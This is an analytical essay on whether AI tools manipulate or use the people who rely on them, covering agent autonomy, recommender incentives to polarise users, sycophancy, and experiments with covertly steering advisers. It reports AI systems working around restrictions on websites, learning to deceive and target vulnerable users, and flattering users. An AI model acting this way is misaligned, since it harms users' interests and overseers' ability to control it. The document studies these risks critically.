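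In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) use the common distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience as it feels from the inside, such as pain or the look of a colour. Access consciousness is the ability to represent one's own mental states and use this to guide what one does. They see little reason at present to think that AI agents have phenomenal consciousness, though they add that very little is understood about it. They are more open to the idea that AI agents have access consciousness, since a system that models its own workings may have the beginnings of it.

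Access consciousness is the more relevant kind for deciding whether an AI tool uses someone, and perhaps even that is unnecessary. Using someone requires a plan in which that person's participation is a means, and people carry out such plans without attending to them. For example, a driver may think about dinner while letting a passenger navigate. One can object that the driver could attend to the plan and is conscious in general. Someone who holds that nothing can be an end for a being that feels nothing should accept the premise that present AI tools lack ends, provided that the tools do feel nothing. In that case, the tools would not use people in the strict sense, but this would not change what they do or how much they affect the choices of the people who rely on them.

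### Goals that people set and goals that agents set

Chai and Railton divide agency into capacities that usually occur together in humans: representation, goal-directedness, forming expectations, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and the autonomy to do these things without outside control. Each comes in degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when dust builds up has a little of several of them, and Chai and Railton see no good reason not to call it an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind.

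In a July 2026 update to the paper, they noted that most current AI agents already have components for reasoning, planning, memory and using tools. If someone asks such an agent for a cinema ticket, it may check showing times, read reviews, consider which films the person liked before and buy the ticket, all without being told to take those steps. But people still set most of the end goals, and the agent's freedom is mainly in choosing the sub-goals needed to reach them.

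Sub-goals alone can cause trouble. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. We would expect a goal-directed system to try another route when it meets an obstacle, and this behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems only do what they are told. But it is not good evidence that a system has adopted a goal nobody gave it, because an agent that pursued its assigned task too persistently would behave the same way.

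Suppose the flat-hunting agent needs its user's payslip to finish an application, so it plans to ask for one. If its plans count as intentions, it intends the user's participation as a means. But the end is the user's own, and the agent is like a secretary who needs the boss to sign a letter. It would be more worrying if the agent also needed permission to read the user's private messages and described the request as routine to get a quick yes. The user's consent would then serve the agent's interpretation of the task, which may no longer be the task the user had in mind. This is about the closest that present systems might plausibly come to using a user in the strict sense.

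### When an agent hires someone

The website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, seems to be a plainer case. Its page *Hire humans for any task* says that AI agents "can now hire people in the real world", and the site holds the payment until the job is done. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes a chain in which a developer builds the agent and limits what it may do, a user gives it a goal and a way to pay, the agent posts a job, and a "tasker" does the work. In one listing from February, an agent wrote that "my human David" needed someone to meet him at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

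David is the agent's user, not the tasker carrying the Pepsi. If the agent used anyone, it used the tasker for David's sake, and the tasker was offered money and could turn the job down. Such a case can show that an AI system is able to make a person's work part of its plan, but not that AI tools use the people who rely on them. A report that "AIs are now hiring humans" is easily mistaken for evidence that they do.

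It is also unclear how often an agent does the hiring. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected the listings that searches returned on 31 May 2026, nearly all from RentAHuman, and kept 779 that advertised a task. In the site's data, the requester was labelled as human in 676 of these (87%), as an agent or bot in 72 (9%), and as "other" in 31. The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 displayed names. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told El País that most listings come from people who run or use agents (Pérez Colomé, *Hire a human*, 2026).

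The labels, which users or the platform supply, don't show who chose the task. YeckehZaare warns that they also cannot show who designed it, supervised it or benefited from it. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site also records whether a job arrived through an agent's connection, a programmer's access key or an ordinary browser. That identifies the channel, but a person can dictate a listing word for word and have an agent post it. To find out whether hiring was the agent's own idea, one would have to know what its user asked for. If David asked only for a cold drink at half past seven and the agent decided to hire somebody, hiring was its sub-goal. One could then apply the causal test by asking whether the agent would have done something else if it had learned that nobody in Barcelona takes such jobs.

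Taskers may be in a difficult position whether a human or an AI agent is behind the listing. Of the 779 listings, 48.5% called for action in the physical world, 37.1% for a photograph as proof, and 30.9% for proof of identity. At least one of physical action, proof of location or repeated checks appeared in 75.0% of the listings with an agent or bot label and 55.3% of those with a human label. YeckehZaare decided on this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis. One listing offered €9 for walking in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason for the task, and someone did it. If genuine consent requires knowing what end one is serving, as Kleingeld argues, that person did not give it, whether a human or an agent thought of the task.

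### The organisations behind the system

In October 2026, a person was paid $70 to stand in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". Pérez Colomé spoke to Peter Weiler, the Hungarian artist who had paid for it because he wanted to try out RentAHuman. Someone who believed the sign would not have known that the idea was Weiler's.

Rehak thinks that talk of AI systems as independent agents generally diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy them for their own purposes. In Rehak's view, AI systems carry out purposes that others set for them, and operators change a system if it does not do what they want. When the results are unpredictable, as with ChatGPT, this is because developers deliberately built in random choices.

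Some steps in this argument are weak. Determinism would not show that a system lacks aims, since human brains may be deterministic too. Rehak's claim that present systems contain no internal representation of their situation fits poorly with agents that keep track of what they have tried and what remains to be done. But the worry about attention does not depend on these steps, because it concerns how people react to certain words. It could be correct even if some AI systems do have aims. Nor would a system's having aims excuse anyone, just as a shop that sends out a pushy salesman is responsible for sending him even though he has intentions of his own.

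### Agency that people fail to notice

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Barnaby Crook raises nearly the opposite concern, that people may see too little agency in some systems and so fail to protect themselves. Crook does not try to decide whether AI systems are agents. After surveying several disciplines, Crook identifies eight dimensions on which systems differ and calls a system's position on all of them its "agential profile". Crook's example is a recommender that a video site trains to maximise viewing time.

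| Dimension | Meaning | Crook's rating of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Starting actions without a prompt from outside | Low to moderate: it needs no supervision but only responds to users |
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about particular results in varied conditions | High: training fits everything it does to one objective |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on one's own goals and reasons | Very low |
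| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | High: training adjusts the whole network at once |
| Embodiment | Having a physical body in an environment | Very low |
| Flexibility | Behaving differently in different contexts | Moderate to high: it tailors choices to each user but cannot invent new kinds of action |
| Learning | Changing with experience | Fairly high, though it needs far more data than an animal |
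| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate: it can plan a sequence but has no lasting memory of its own |

The ratings are rough, as Crook says, and a 2026 AI agent would score higher on autonomy and temporal coherence, but how the high and low ratings line up with human psychology matters more. People recognise agents quickly and without thinking, mainly from signs such as a body, self-started movement, goal-directed behaviour and persistence over time. Other properties make an agent hard to "negotiate", Crook's term for dealing with an agent while still achieving one's own goals. A runner who meets a growling dog recognises it as an agent at once and slows down. A recommender doesn't prompt this caution, because it has no body and does nothing until someone opens the app, yet it learns, adapts to each viewer and pursues its objective effectively.

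This combination is risky only if the system works against its user, and Crook defines that without mentioning intent. A system is adversarial to a person if it behaves as though it were maximising some score, and the score depends on that person acting contrary to their higher-order goals. These are goals that people choose on reflection and reconsider from time to time, such as staying healthy or finishing a degree. Roughly, doing *x* is contrary to a goal *y* if the person would be more likely to achieve *y* by doing some reasonable alternative *x*′:

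P(*y* | *x*) < P(*y* | *x*′).

The definition depends only on behaviour, so a system can meet it without representing the person's goals or having any ill will. One can apply the definition to a recommender without first deciding whether the recommender wants anything.

The word "depends" is a problem because a recommender scored on viewing time gets the same credit for an hour that a viewer is happy to have spent as for an hour that she regrets. Her goals don't affect the score, so a high score doesn't require her to fail at them. Crook answers that the definition applies when the extra use is in fact contrary to the user's goals. If she has decided to stop after 60 minutes, she and the recommender are not in conflict until then, but afterwards the score can rise only if she watches longer than she intended. It therefore seems better to call a system adversarial to a particular person in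 a particular situation than to call a whole product adversarial.

Crook then gives four conditions for when a system's agential profile helps to explain a harm. First, the person must be harmed by acting against her higher-order goals while dealing with the system. Second, the system must be adversarial to her. Third, the harm would have been absent or milder if the system had lacked its agent-like abilities. Fourth, the harm would also have been absent or milder if she had recognised the system as an agent.

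Crook applies these conditions to compulsive use of video and social media. Many users say they spend more time on these platforms than they would like, and Crook cites a 2018 study by Hasan and colleagues, which found that using recommender systems increased excessive viewing on video sites. This evidence only partly supports the third condition, because a plain list of the most popular videos might also keep people watching too long. Crook regards the fourth condition as the most contentious. Researchers have found that people respond differently to the same system when it is called "AI" rather than, for example, a "computer program". But this doesn't show that viewers who thought of the recommender as an agent would close the app sooner.

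Chat assistants may lead people to make the reverse mistake of overestimating a system's agency. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements into questions as a therapist might, and was astonished when people credited it with empathy. Crook accepts that overestimation is also a risk, and argues that neither "tool" nor "agent" helps people reason well about systems with such unfamiliar combinations of traits.

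Crook suggests that if experiments show that recognising agency makes people more careful, the law could require companies to tell users when they are dealing with a partly agent-like system. The notice could tell viewers that the site has trained its recommendations to keep them watching. This would warn them about the system and also name the company that set its goal, whereas a notice that mentioned only the system would be open to Rehak's objection.

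## How a system without aims can steer people

A news site that trains its recommender on clicks alone can end up making its readers more partisan. Nobody at the site has to want this, and the recommender doesn't need beliefs, desires or anything at stake. If some posts change readers' opinions in ways that make them click more, the training will favour those posts.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

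*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives designers a way to spot this risk before they build anything. It represents the decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which a square stands for the decision, a diamond for the reward and circles for the other variables. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the square means that the system has that information when it decides.

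In their example, a system chooses posts for a user and earns its reward from clicks. The designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, but they don't want it to polarise the user in order to get more clicks. The important part of the diagram has two routes from the decision to the reward:

- posts → clicks
- posts → user's opinion → clicks

The first route is the intended one, in which people click on posts that interest them. In the second, posts can change a user's opinion, which then affects what the user clicks on later. The full diagram also includes the user's original opinion, but no arrow runs from the posts to it, because posts can't change what the user thought before seeing them.

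The second route can create an instrumental control incentive. Let *U* be the total reward and *X* some variable, such as the user's opinion. Now imagine that *X* takes the value it would have had under a different decision *d*, while the actual decision still has all its other effects. Call the reward in that case *U*(*X*ᵈ). There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, under every optimal policy, some alternative *d* gives

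E[*U*(*X*ᵈ) | *c*] ≠ E[*U* | *c*],

where *c* is what the system knows when it decides. In other words, the decision affects the expected reward by way of *X*. The word "incentive" may suggest someone who feels tempted, but the definition mentions only rewards and probabilities. It describes the decision problem, whatever is solving it.

The system must also be able to affect the variable. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but it may have no way to bring that about. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) use this case in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* to explain that an earlier definition was too broad because it required only that control be useful.

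Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to *X* and from *X* to the reward. The user's later opinion is on such a path, unlike the original opinion. But a path shows only that an incentive is possible. If polarised users clicked on the same posts as everyone else, the path would still be in the diagram, but changing users' opinions would not affect the reward.

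### Two rounds of recommendations

Suppose a recommender shows a user two posts, one after the other, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. A neutral user clicks on an ordinary post with probability 0.5 and on a partisan post with probability 0.4. Seeing a partisan post polarises the user half the time, and a polarised user clicks on partisan posts with probability 0.8. Before the second round, the user's behaviour shows whether they have been polarised, and the recommender then shows whichever post they are now more likely to click on.

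Two ordinary posts earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected clicks. If the recommender starts with a partisan post, it earns

0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4 + 0.65 = 1.05.

Starting with a partisan post loses 0.1 clicks in the first round and gains 0.15 in the second. Applying the definition means keeping the partisan first post but giving the user the neutral opinion that an ordinary post would have left. The expected reward then falls from 1.05 to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the difference of 0.15 is the part of the reward that comes through the user's opinion.

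A learning algorithm that tries both openings on many users can detect this without representing opinions. With about 1,600 sessions of each kind, the difference of 0.05 is around twice its standard error, and a busy site would have that many sessions within minutes.

The result depends on whether the recommender can see how the user reacts before choosing the next post, and on how many rounds of rewards it counts. If it had to choose both posts in advance, its best plan with a partisan opening would be two partisan posts, with an expected total of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, the same as for two ordinary posts. A recommender that counted only the next click would always choose the ordinary post. Over ten rounds, a single partisan opening would raise the expected total from 5.0 to 6.25, provided the polarisation lasted.

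If a partisan post polarises users with probability *q*, starting with one earns 0.9 + 0.3*q*, which is more than the 1.0 from ordinary posts only when *q* is above one third. At *q* = 0.2 it earns 0.96, so the recommender sticks to ordinary posts. There is still an instrumental control incentive on opinion under the definition, because the recommender would get more clicks if it could polarise users without losing any clicks in the process. Such an incentive is therefore a reason to check the numbers, which the diagram doesn't contain. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that it requires designers to know what causes what.

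The definition also leaves out side effects. A site might recommend baking videos because people click on them, and its viewers might start eating more cake. If cake-eating has no effect on clicks, there is no incentive to increase it, but the site has still steered what people eat.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make, instead of the clicks the user actually makes. In the example, starting with a partisan post would then score 0.4 in the first round and at most 0.5 in the second, because polarising the user would no longer raise the reward. The total would be at most 0.9, which is less than the 1.0 for two ordinary posts.

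This works only if the predictions are about the original user. Everitt and colleagues say one way to get such predictions is to train the model on how many clicks each post would receive if the site offered it alone.

Kenton and colleagues note that sites commonly train click predictors on past behaviour, which can bring the incentive back. Suppose the training records cover earlier users who began neutral, some of whom saw a partisan post first. Half of those became polarised, and their later clicks went into the records. The predictor would learn that a neutral user who starts with a partisan post makes 1.05 clicks on average. That prediction would include the effect of changing the user's mind, even though the predictor's input describes the user before any change.

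Both versions of the redesign have the same diagram. To tell them apart, Kenton and colleagues apply their test for agents, which asks whether the system would learn a different policy if people reacted differently to recommendations. A system whose predictor was trained on old behaviour would. If partisan posts had never polarised anyone, the records would show no benefit from them, and the system would not have learned to open with them. By this test, it influences people in a goal-directed way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only when the rules connecting the other variables, including the rule that turns posts into predicted clicks, do not depend on one another.

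A faithful prediction of the original user can also become outdated. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe someone who becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the site. A recommender that relied on an old model of this person would keep offering too little politics. Updating the model would solve that, but designers would then need to separate changes caused by the recommendations from other changes, a problem Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as unsolved. The redesign is still useful where interests change slowly or where the site can test posts one at a time, but designers would need to maintain the reward after installing it.

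### Tampering with simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find such a strategy by itself. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes users' preferences to earn more reward later. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can check this in a simulation without deciding what, if anything, the recommender intends.

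Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on other posts with probability 0.1. Posts from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation among social media users.

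The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and corrects the estimates through trial and error. Its version of Q-learning is guaranteed to approach the best policy eventually, so the recommender should learn to tamper if tampering increases its total reward.

With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session it showed left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often than at the start. For the strong-left user, each right-wing post drew 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one, but it could help raise the expected clicks on every later left-wing post by as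 much as 0.35. With right-wing users it did the reverse. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it kept mainly to centrist posts. The same phases appeared with simulated users that were not in its training.

A much cruder policy earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first ten recommendations and then staying with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the algorithm settled on tampering each time they retrained it, even though a safer policy would have done nearly as well. The result is also somewhat encouraging, because if the same holds on real sites, a provider could give up tampering without losing much, though it would have to notice the tampering first.

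The polarising effect was built into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show how easily real people polarise. The simulated users also had no source of political news except the recommender. But the experiment does show that an ordinary algorithm, rewarded only for clicks, can learn a three-phase strategy that a human observer would probably call manipulative. If the users wanted to stay open-minded, the recommender would also be adversarial to them in Crook's sense.

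### Training on approval

Language-model assistants often learn from ratings instead of clicks. The rating, and therefore the reward, depends on what the user believes about an answer. Accuracy can raise the user's opinion of an answer, but so can flattery or a more confident tone. Training on approval can therefore encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they would like to hear.

Flattery can earn a good rating without changing anyone's opinion. A user who already thinks that a business plan is brilliant may like an answer that agrees. But the answer may also lead the user to invest more money in the plan. In that case, the training has steered the user even though the reward did not depend on the investment.

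In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings modelled on practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

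Even if only 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that can identify them can get slightly higher ratings by manipulating only them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest answer gets a thumbs-up from half of all users, while a manipulative answer gets one from 90% of vulnerable users but only 20% of the rest. Manipulating everybody would lower the approval rate to about 21%, but manipulating only the vulnerable would raise it from 50% to 50.8%. The provider would hardly notice the change in its average ratings, and a tester who did not resemble a vulnerable user would see nothing wrong.

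The study's users were simulated, so it is evidence about what training does when some people are easy to manipulate, but it doesn't measure how many such people there are. It still weakens the common reassurance that a tool that treats nearly everyone well must have learned to treat people well in general.

The best-known real case of sycophancy is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, says that the company's safety team had flagged this version as excessively sycophantic and that people who tested it came back more often. This second-hand account is weak evidence about what happened inside OpenAI, but it illustrates another way steering can arise. A company that compares several versions and releases the one people return to most is selecting for return visits, even if training never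 rewarded them.

One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that sycophancy appeals much more to users who don't realise that the model flatters everyone else too. If so, telling users this might help, though a model that learns from their ratings could learn to flatter them less obviously.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A tool can also steer people by making forecasts that become accurate because people act on them. Suppose an evening class will run only if enough people sign up, and a tool publishes a forecast of whether the class will run. If the tool predicts that the class will be cancelled, few people sign up and it is cancelled, but if the tool predicts that the class will run, enough people usually sign up for it to run.

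A score for accuracy therefore doesn't favour the outcome people want, and may even favour the other one. If forecasts of cancellation come true 99% of the time and forecasts that a class will run come true 90% of the time, a system rewarded for being right will learn to forecast cancellation. As in the recommendation example, the forecast affects what people do, and what they do affects the score.

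This incentive depends on how the system learns. A model trained only on records from before anyone saw its forecasts has no incentive to influence people, because the recorded outcomes have already happened. A provider can create the incentive later by rewarding the model for live forecasts.

Retraining can cause trouble even without such a reward. Suppose an employer's software forecasts that a new employee will leave within a year. Her manager sees the forecast and gives the best training to somebody else, and she leaves because she isn't learning anything. The employer records her departure as a correct forecast and trains the next version of the software on it. Checking the forecasts against what happened would make the software look better than it is. The employer could find the mistake by hiding the forecasts from some managers at random and comparing how many employees leave with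 and without them.

### Plans that bring people back

*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a related problem with the planning tool that Karnofsky proposed, which ranks plans and leaves people to carry them out. A good plan uses whatever resources are available, including the tool itself. If a plan is more likely to succeed when the tool supervises it, the tool will give higher rankings to plans that bring people back for more advice. Armstrong concludes that the tool's plans will favor some outcomes over others even if the tool itself has no preferences.

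Suppose someone asks an AI tool for the best way to get a small café out of debt. A written plan has a 60% chance of working, and the same plan plus a weekly consultation with the tool has a 70% chance because the tool can correct mistakes. A tool that ranks plans by their chance of success will put the second one first. It doesn't aim to be consulted, and would rank weekly meetings with an accountant higher still if they gave the café a 75% chance.

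Armstrong's second point is that a tool relies on people to take each step, so a plan they would stop halfway has little chance of success. Plans that people will want to continue, or at least won't want to stop until it is too late, therefore rank higher. This excludes many terrible plans, but it also favours plans whose drawbacks are hard to see, so people's power to refuse becomes another factor in the ranking.

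*Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) suggests that, for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A less direct plan would be to get people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

Several readers were unconvinced. One replied that a tool in Karnofsky's sense only reports which plans would score highest and isn't trying to bring about that score. Another pointed out that someone who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get a route to Timbuktu. These replies somewhat weaken the stronger claim, which requires a tool that can plan its own transformation and perhaps hide it, but they are less effective against the café example, where an honest report of the best plan is enough to bring the owner back every week.

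If the owner cared only about the debt, the tool gave her good advice. But if she also wanted to learn to run the café by herself, the ranking left out something important, and she may not notice because each consultation does help. Armstrong offers an argument rather than an experiment, so we don't know how often current assistants rank plans this way. A simple test would be to ask for plans with and without a stated wish to become independent, and compare the number of recommended consultations.

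### Personas that users helped to spread

The chatbot characters that spread in 2025 are a harder case, because people passed them on voluntarily and often enthusiastically. In the functional sense, a character or its text uses people if it has features that persist because they get people to copy it. The characters may have spread because the most contagious texts survived, because users liked the characters and wanted to share them, or because the models tended to produce them.

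Adele Lopez, in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next three months and a sudden increase at the start of April. Lopez thought an update on 27 March was a more likely cause than the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that many people blamed, which came out only in late April. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August but restored it within days after users campaigned for its return. The sudden increase and the decline after the withdrawal both fit a change in the model better than a slow process of copying and selection, although Lopez may have missed earlier cases.

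The characters shared an interest in spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Lopez thought that these themes had arisen independently in most cases. One reason was that users were upset to find what looked like their own insights in other people's posts. This is evidence against selection among texts as the main explanation. If the characters arose separately, a common cause is more likely than copying, and the obvious candidate is that most of the users were talking to the same model.

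In an experiment reported in *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) selected messages for how well they spread among AI agents, with no human users involved. Language about consciousness, persistence and resonance kept appearing, largely regardless of topic, and even messages about protecting whales acquired some of it. Human taste therefore isn't needed to produce these themes. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that models may associate them with the spread of ideas. But a language model wrote the variations they selected from, so the themes may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

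Human taste matters more in explaining why people posted the texts. Lopez grants that users often wanted to bring out the unusual behaviour and then show it off. A reader went further and argued that many of them may have believed they were helping conscious beings in distress. Posting a strange manifesto would be reasonable for someone who believed that, and "misguided altruism" would describe it better than parasitism. The reader compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that makes people build churches, without mentioning what Christians believe.

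Lopez replied that a host's good motives don't prevent something from being a parasite, and that an ant with a fungal infection might feel happy about spreading it. This is true of parasites in general, but it doesn't show that the text exists now because it was copied in the past, and users' beliefs could be part of any such explanation. If claims of suffering make people more willing to share a text, texts with those claims will spread further, whether or not the claims are true. Selection here works through users' preferences, so the two explanations are compatible.

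The "seeds" that users posted to call up similar characters are the best candidates for functional use. According to Lopez, users and their chatbots designed and tested them for this purpose. A seed that survived because it had worked for earlier users has a function, roughly as a sales script does. But the people who tested it usually wanted it to work, so they were using it as much as they were spreading it.

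In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas proposed a test of how strong the selection is. Strong selection should produce distinct varieties suited to different ways of spreading, such as texts that spread quickly on public forums and characters that maintain long private relationships. Douglas wrote that if the characters still looked much the same in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. Checking this would require comparable samples from both years, and private relationships are much harder to sample than Reddit posts.

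A commenter on the same essay offered a simpler explanation. Vaguely spiritual language is common in the text models learn from, and some people find it extremely engaging, so a model trained to maximise engagement or approval would quickly learn to use it with them. This resembles the targeting that Williams and Carroll found with simulated users. It would also explain why similar characters appeared in many separate conversations, which copying between users does not explain. On present evidence, the model's training probably explains most of the characters' traits, and the users' own wishes probably explain most of the posting, while selection among texts explains little beyond the seeds.

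## When a company uses people through an AI tool

A travel agent who earns commission uses customers to make a living, but few customers mind, because they want the trip, know the agent is selling something, and can get a price from another agent. If a company replaced the agent with an AI tool that had no goals of its own, the company could use its customers in the same harmless way.

Now suppose that one airline pays double commission, so the agent recommends its €400 ticket as the best available, although an equivalent flight costs €220. The customer still gets to Lisbon and may be glad she went, but she is worse off than she would have been with the advice she thought she was getting. She agreed to buy the ticket without knowing that the agent recommended it for the commission, so by Kleingeld's standard the agent lacks her genuine consent. A provider therefore can't defend its tool just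 by showing that users gain something from it. In ordinary commerce both sides gain and both know the terms, but a customer whose adviser secretly works for someone else doesn't know them.

### An adviser with a hidden objective

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily such an adviser can change people's minds. The journal PNAS published the study in September 2026.

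The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each person worked through three situations, playing the role of someone with stated needs. The purchase decisions involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The emotional problems were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

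Each situation had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. For purchases, the bad options were a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist, an over-budget product with needless features, and a low-priced product with a subscription that cost too much in the long run. For emotional problems, they were avoidance, venting without reflection, and self-blame.

Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user. A second had a hidden objective, scored in its prompt as 100 points for moving the user to one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and 0 for the best. A third had the same objective plus a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt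 trips and false urgency.

The points were only words in a prompt, and the model could follow the instruction without wanting them. The experiment is therefore similar to the commercial case, in which the tool has no goals of its own and someone else gives it one.

| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
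| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

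These figures come from the results section of the 2025 preprint. Its abstract gives slightly different rates for harmful purchases, 62.3% with the hidden objective and 35.8% with the neutral adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) says the PNAS version reports that the hidden objective multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) misreports this as people choosing badly "five to eight times more often", which confuses odds with frequency. A rise from 28.3% to 61.4%, for example, roughly doubles the frequency and quadruples the odds.

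The list of tactics made almost no difference to how many people switched to a bad option. In the purchases, it may even have made the adviser's motive easier to notice, since more than twice as many participants mentioned an ulterior motive. So a company could steer its users without a psychologist's help. It would also learn little about the harm from a satisfaction survey, because most people found even the misleading advisers helpful.

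The size of the effect outside the laboratory is less certain. People may be more careful with their own money than with an imaginary budget, and few discuss a fitness tracker with a chatbot for ten turns. People who used the neutral adviser also switched to harmful options fairly often, which Sabour and colleagues think may reflect biases in the model.

Expertise doesn't seem to give much protection against being steered by an AI tool. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians anonymised cases from their own field and an AI assistant that secretly steered them towards either correct or harmful decisions. The rate of harmful decisions was 2% when the assistant steered towards correct decisions and 49% when it steered towards harmful ones. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision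 with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant.

### Knowing about the conflict of interest

In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, participants' payments depended on what they chose. They set up a savings plan and picked one of two providers whose funds followed the same index. The first provider deducted a small commission from each contribution and kept 9% of the savings when the plan ended. The second provider's commission was three times as high, but its closing charge was only 3%. If someone contributes *x* each time, the commission is *β* and the final charge is a share *α*, the plan pays out

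(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*)*G*,

where *G* depends only on how the index moves and is the same for both providers. For almost any given contribution, therefore, one provider pays more whatever the market does. Suppose the commissions are £1 and £3. A contribution of £50 is worth 49 × 0.91 = £44.59 with the first provider and 47 × 0.97 = £45.59 with the second, before any growth. For contributions below about £33, the first provider is better.

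This makes it possible to say that a person chose wrongly without knowing their attitude to risk. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that 64% of people chose the better provider with no advice. The figure was 87% when a chatbot had secret instructions to promote the better provider and 34% when it had instructions to promote the worse one. Human advisers who earned £2.50 for a successful recommendation were less effective, and 49% of their clients still chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one.

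In another version, the researchers introduced the chatbot as the bank's own and told investors that another participant, playing the bank, would earn money depending on their choice. The disclosure hardly mattered, since 35% chose well when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. These investors knew the bank had a stake in their choice, so it was closer to having their consent than the secretive travel agent was. But knowing that an adviser has a motive doesn't help much if you can't check the advice, and more than a third of people had got this choice wrong without any advice.

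In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI assistant. A fifth of the catalogue had been randomly designated as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine, about what chance would give, and 61.2% of the time with a persuasive assistant. Labelling the sponsored books did not significantly reduce the effect. The experiment shows that the assistants redirected people's choices, but not that people were worse off, since a randomly sponsored book may be as good as any other.

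### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

In all these experiments, somebody instructed the tool to steer people. A company that trains or tests its tool to increase sales might never give such an instruction, and philosophers disagree about whether the company could still be guilty of manipulation.

Robert Noggle describes manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator intends to make someone violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion, for example by believing something false. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, thinks this account misses cases in which nobody intends a trick. One of Klenk's examples is software that shows visitors two versions of a web page and automatically keeps the more effective one. The version it keeps may make it very hard to cancel a subscription, even though the site's owner only wanted more sales.

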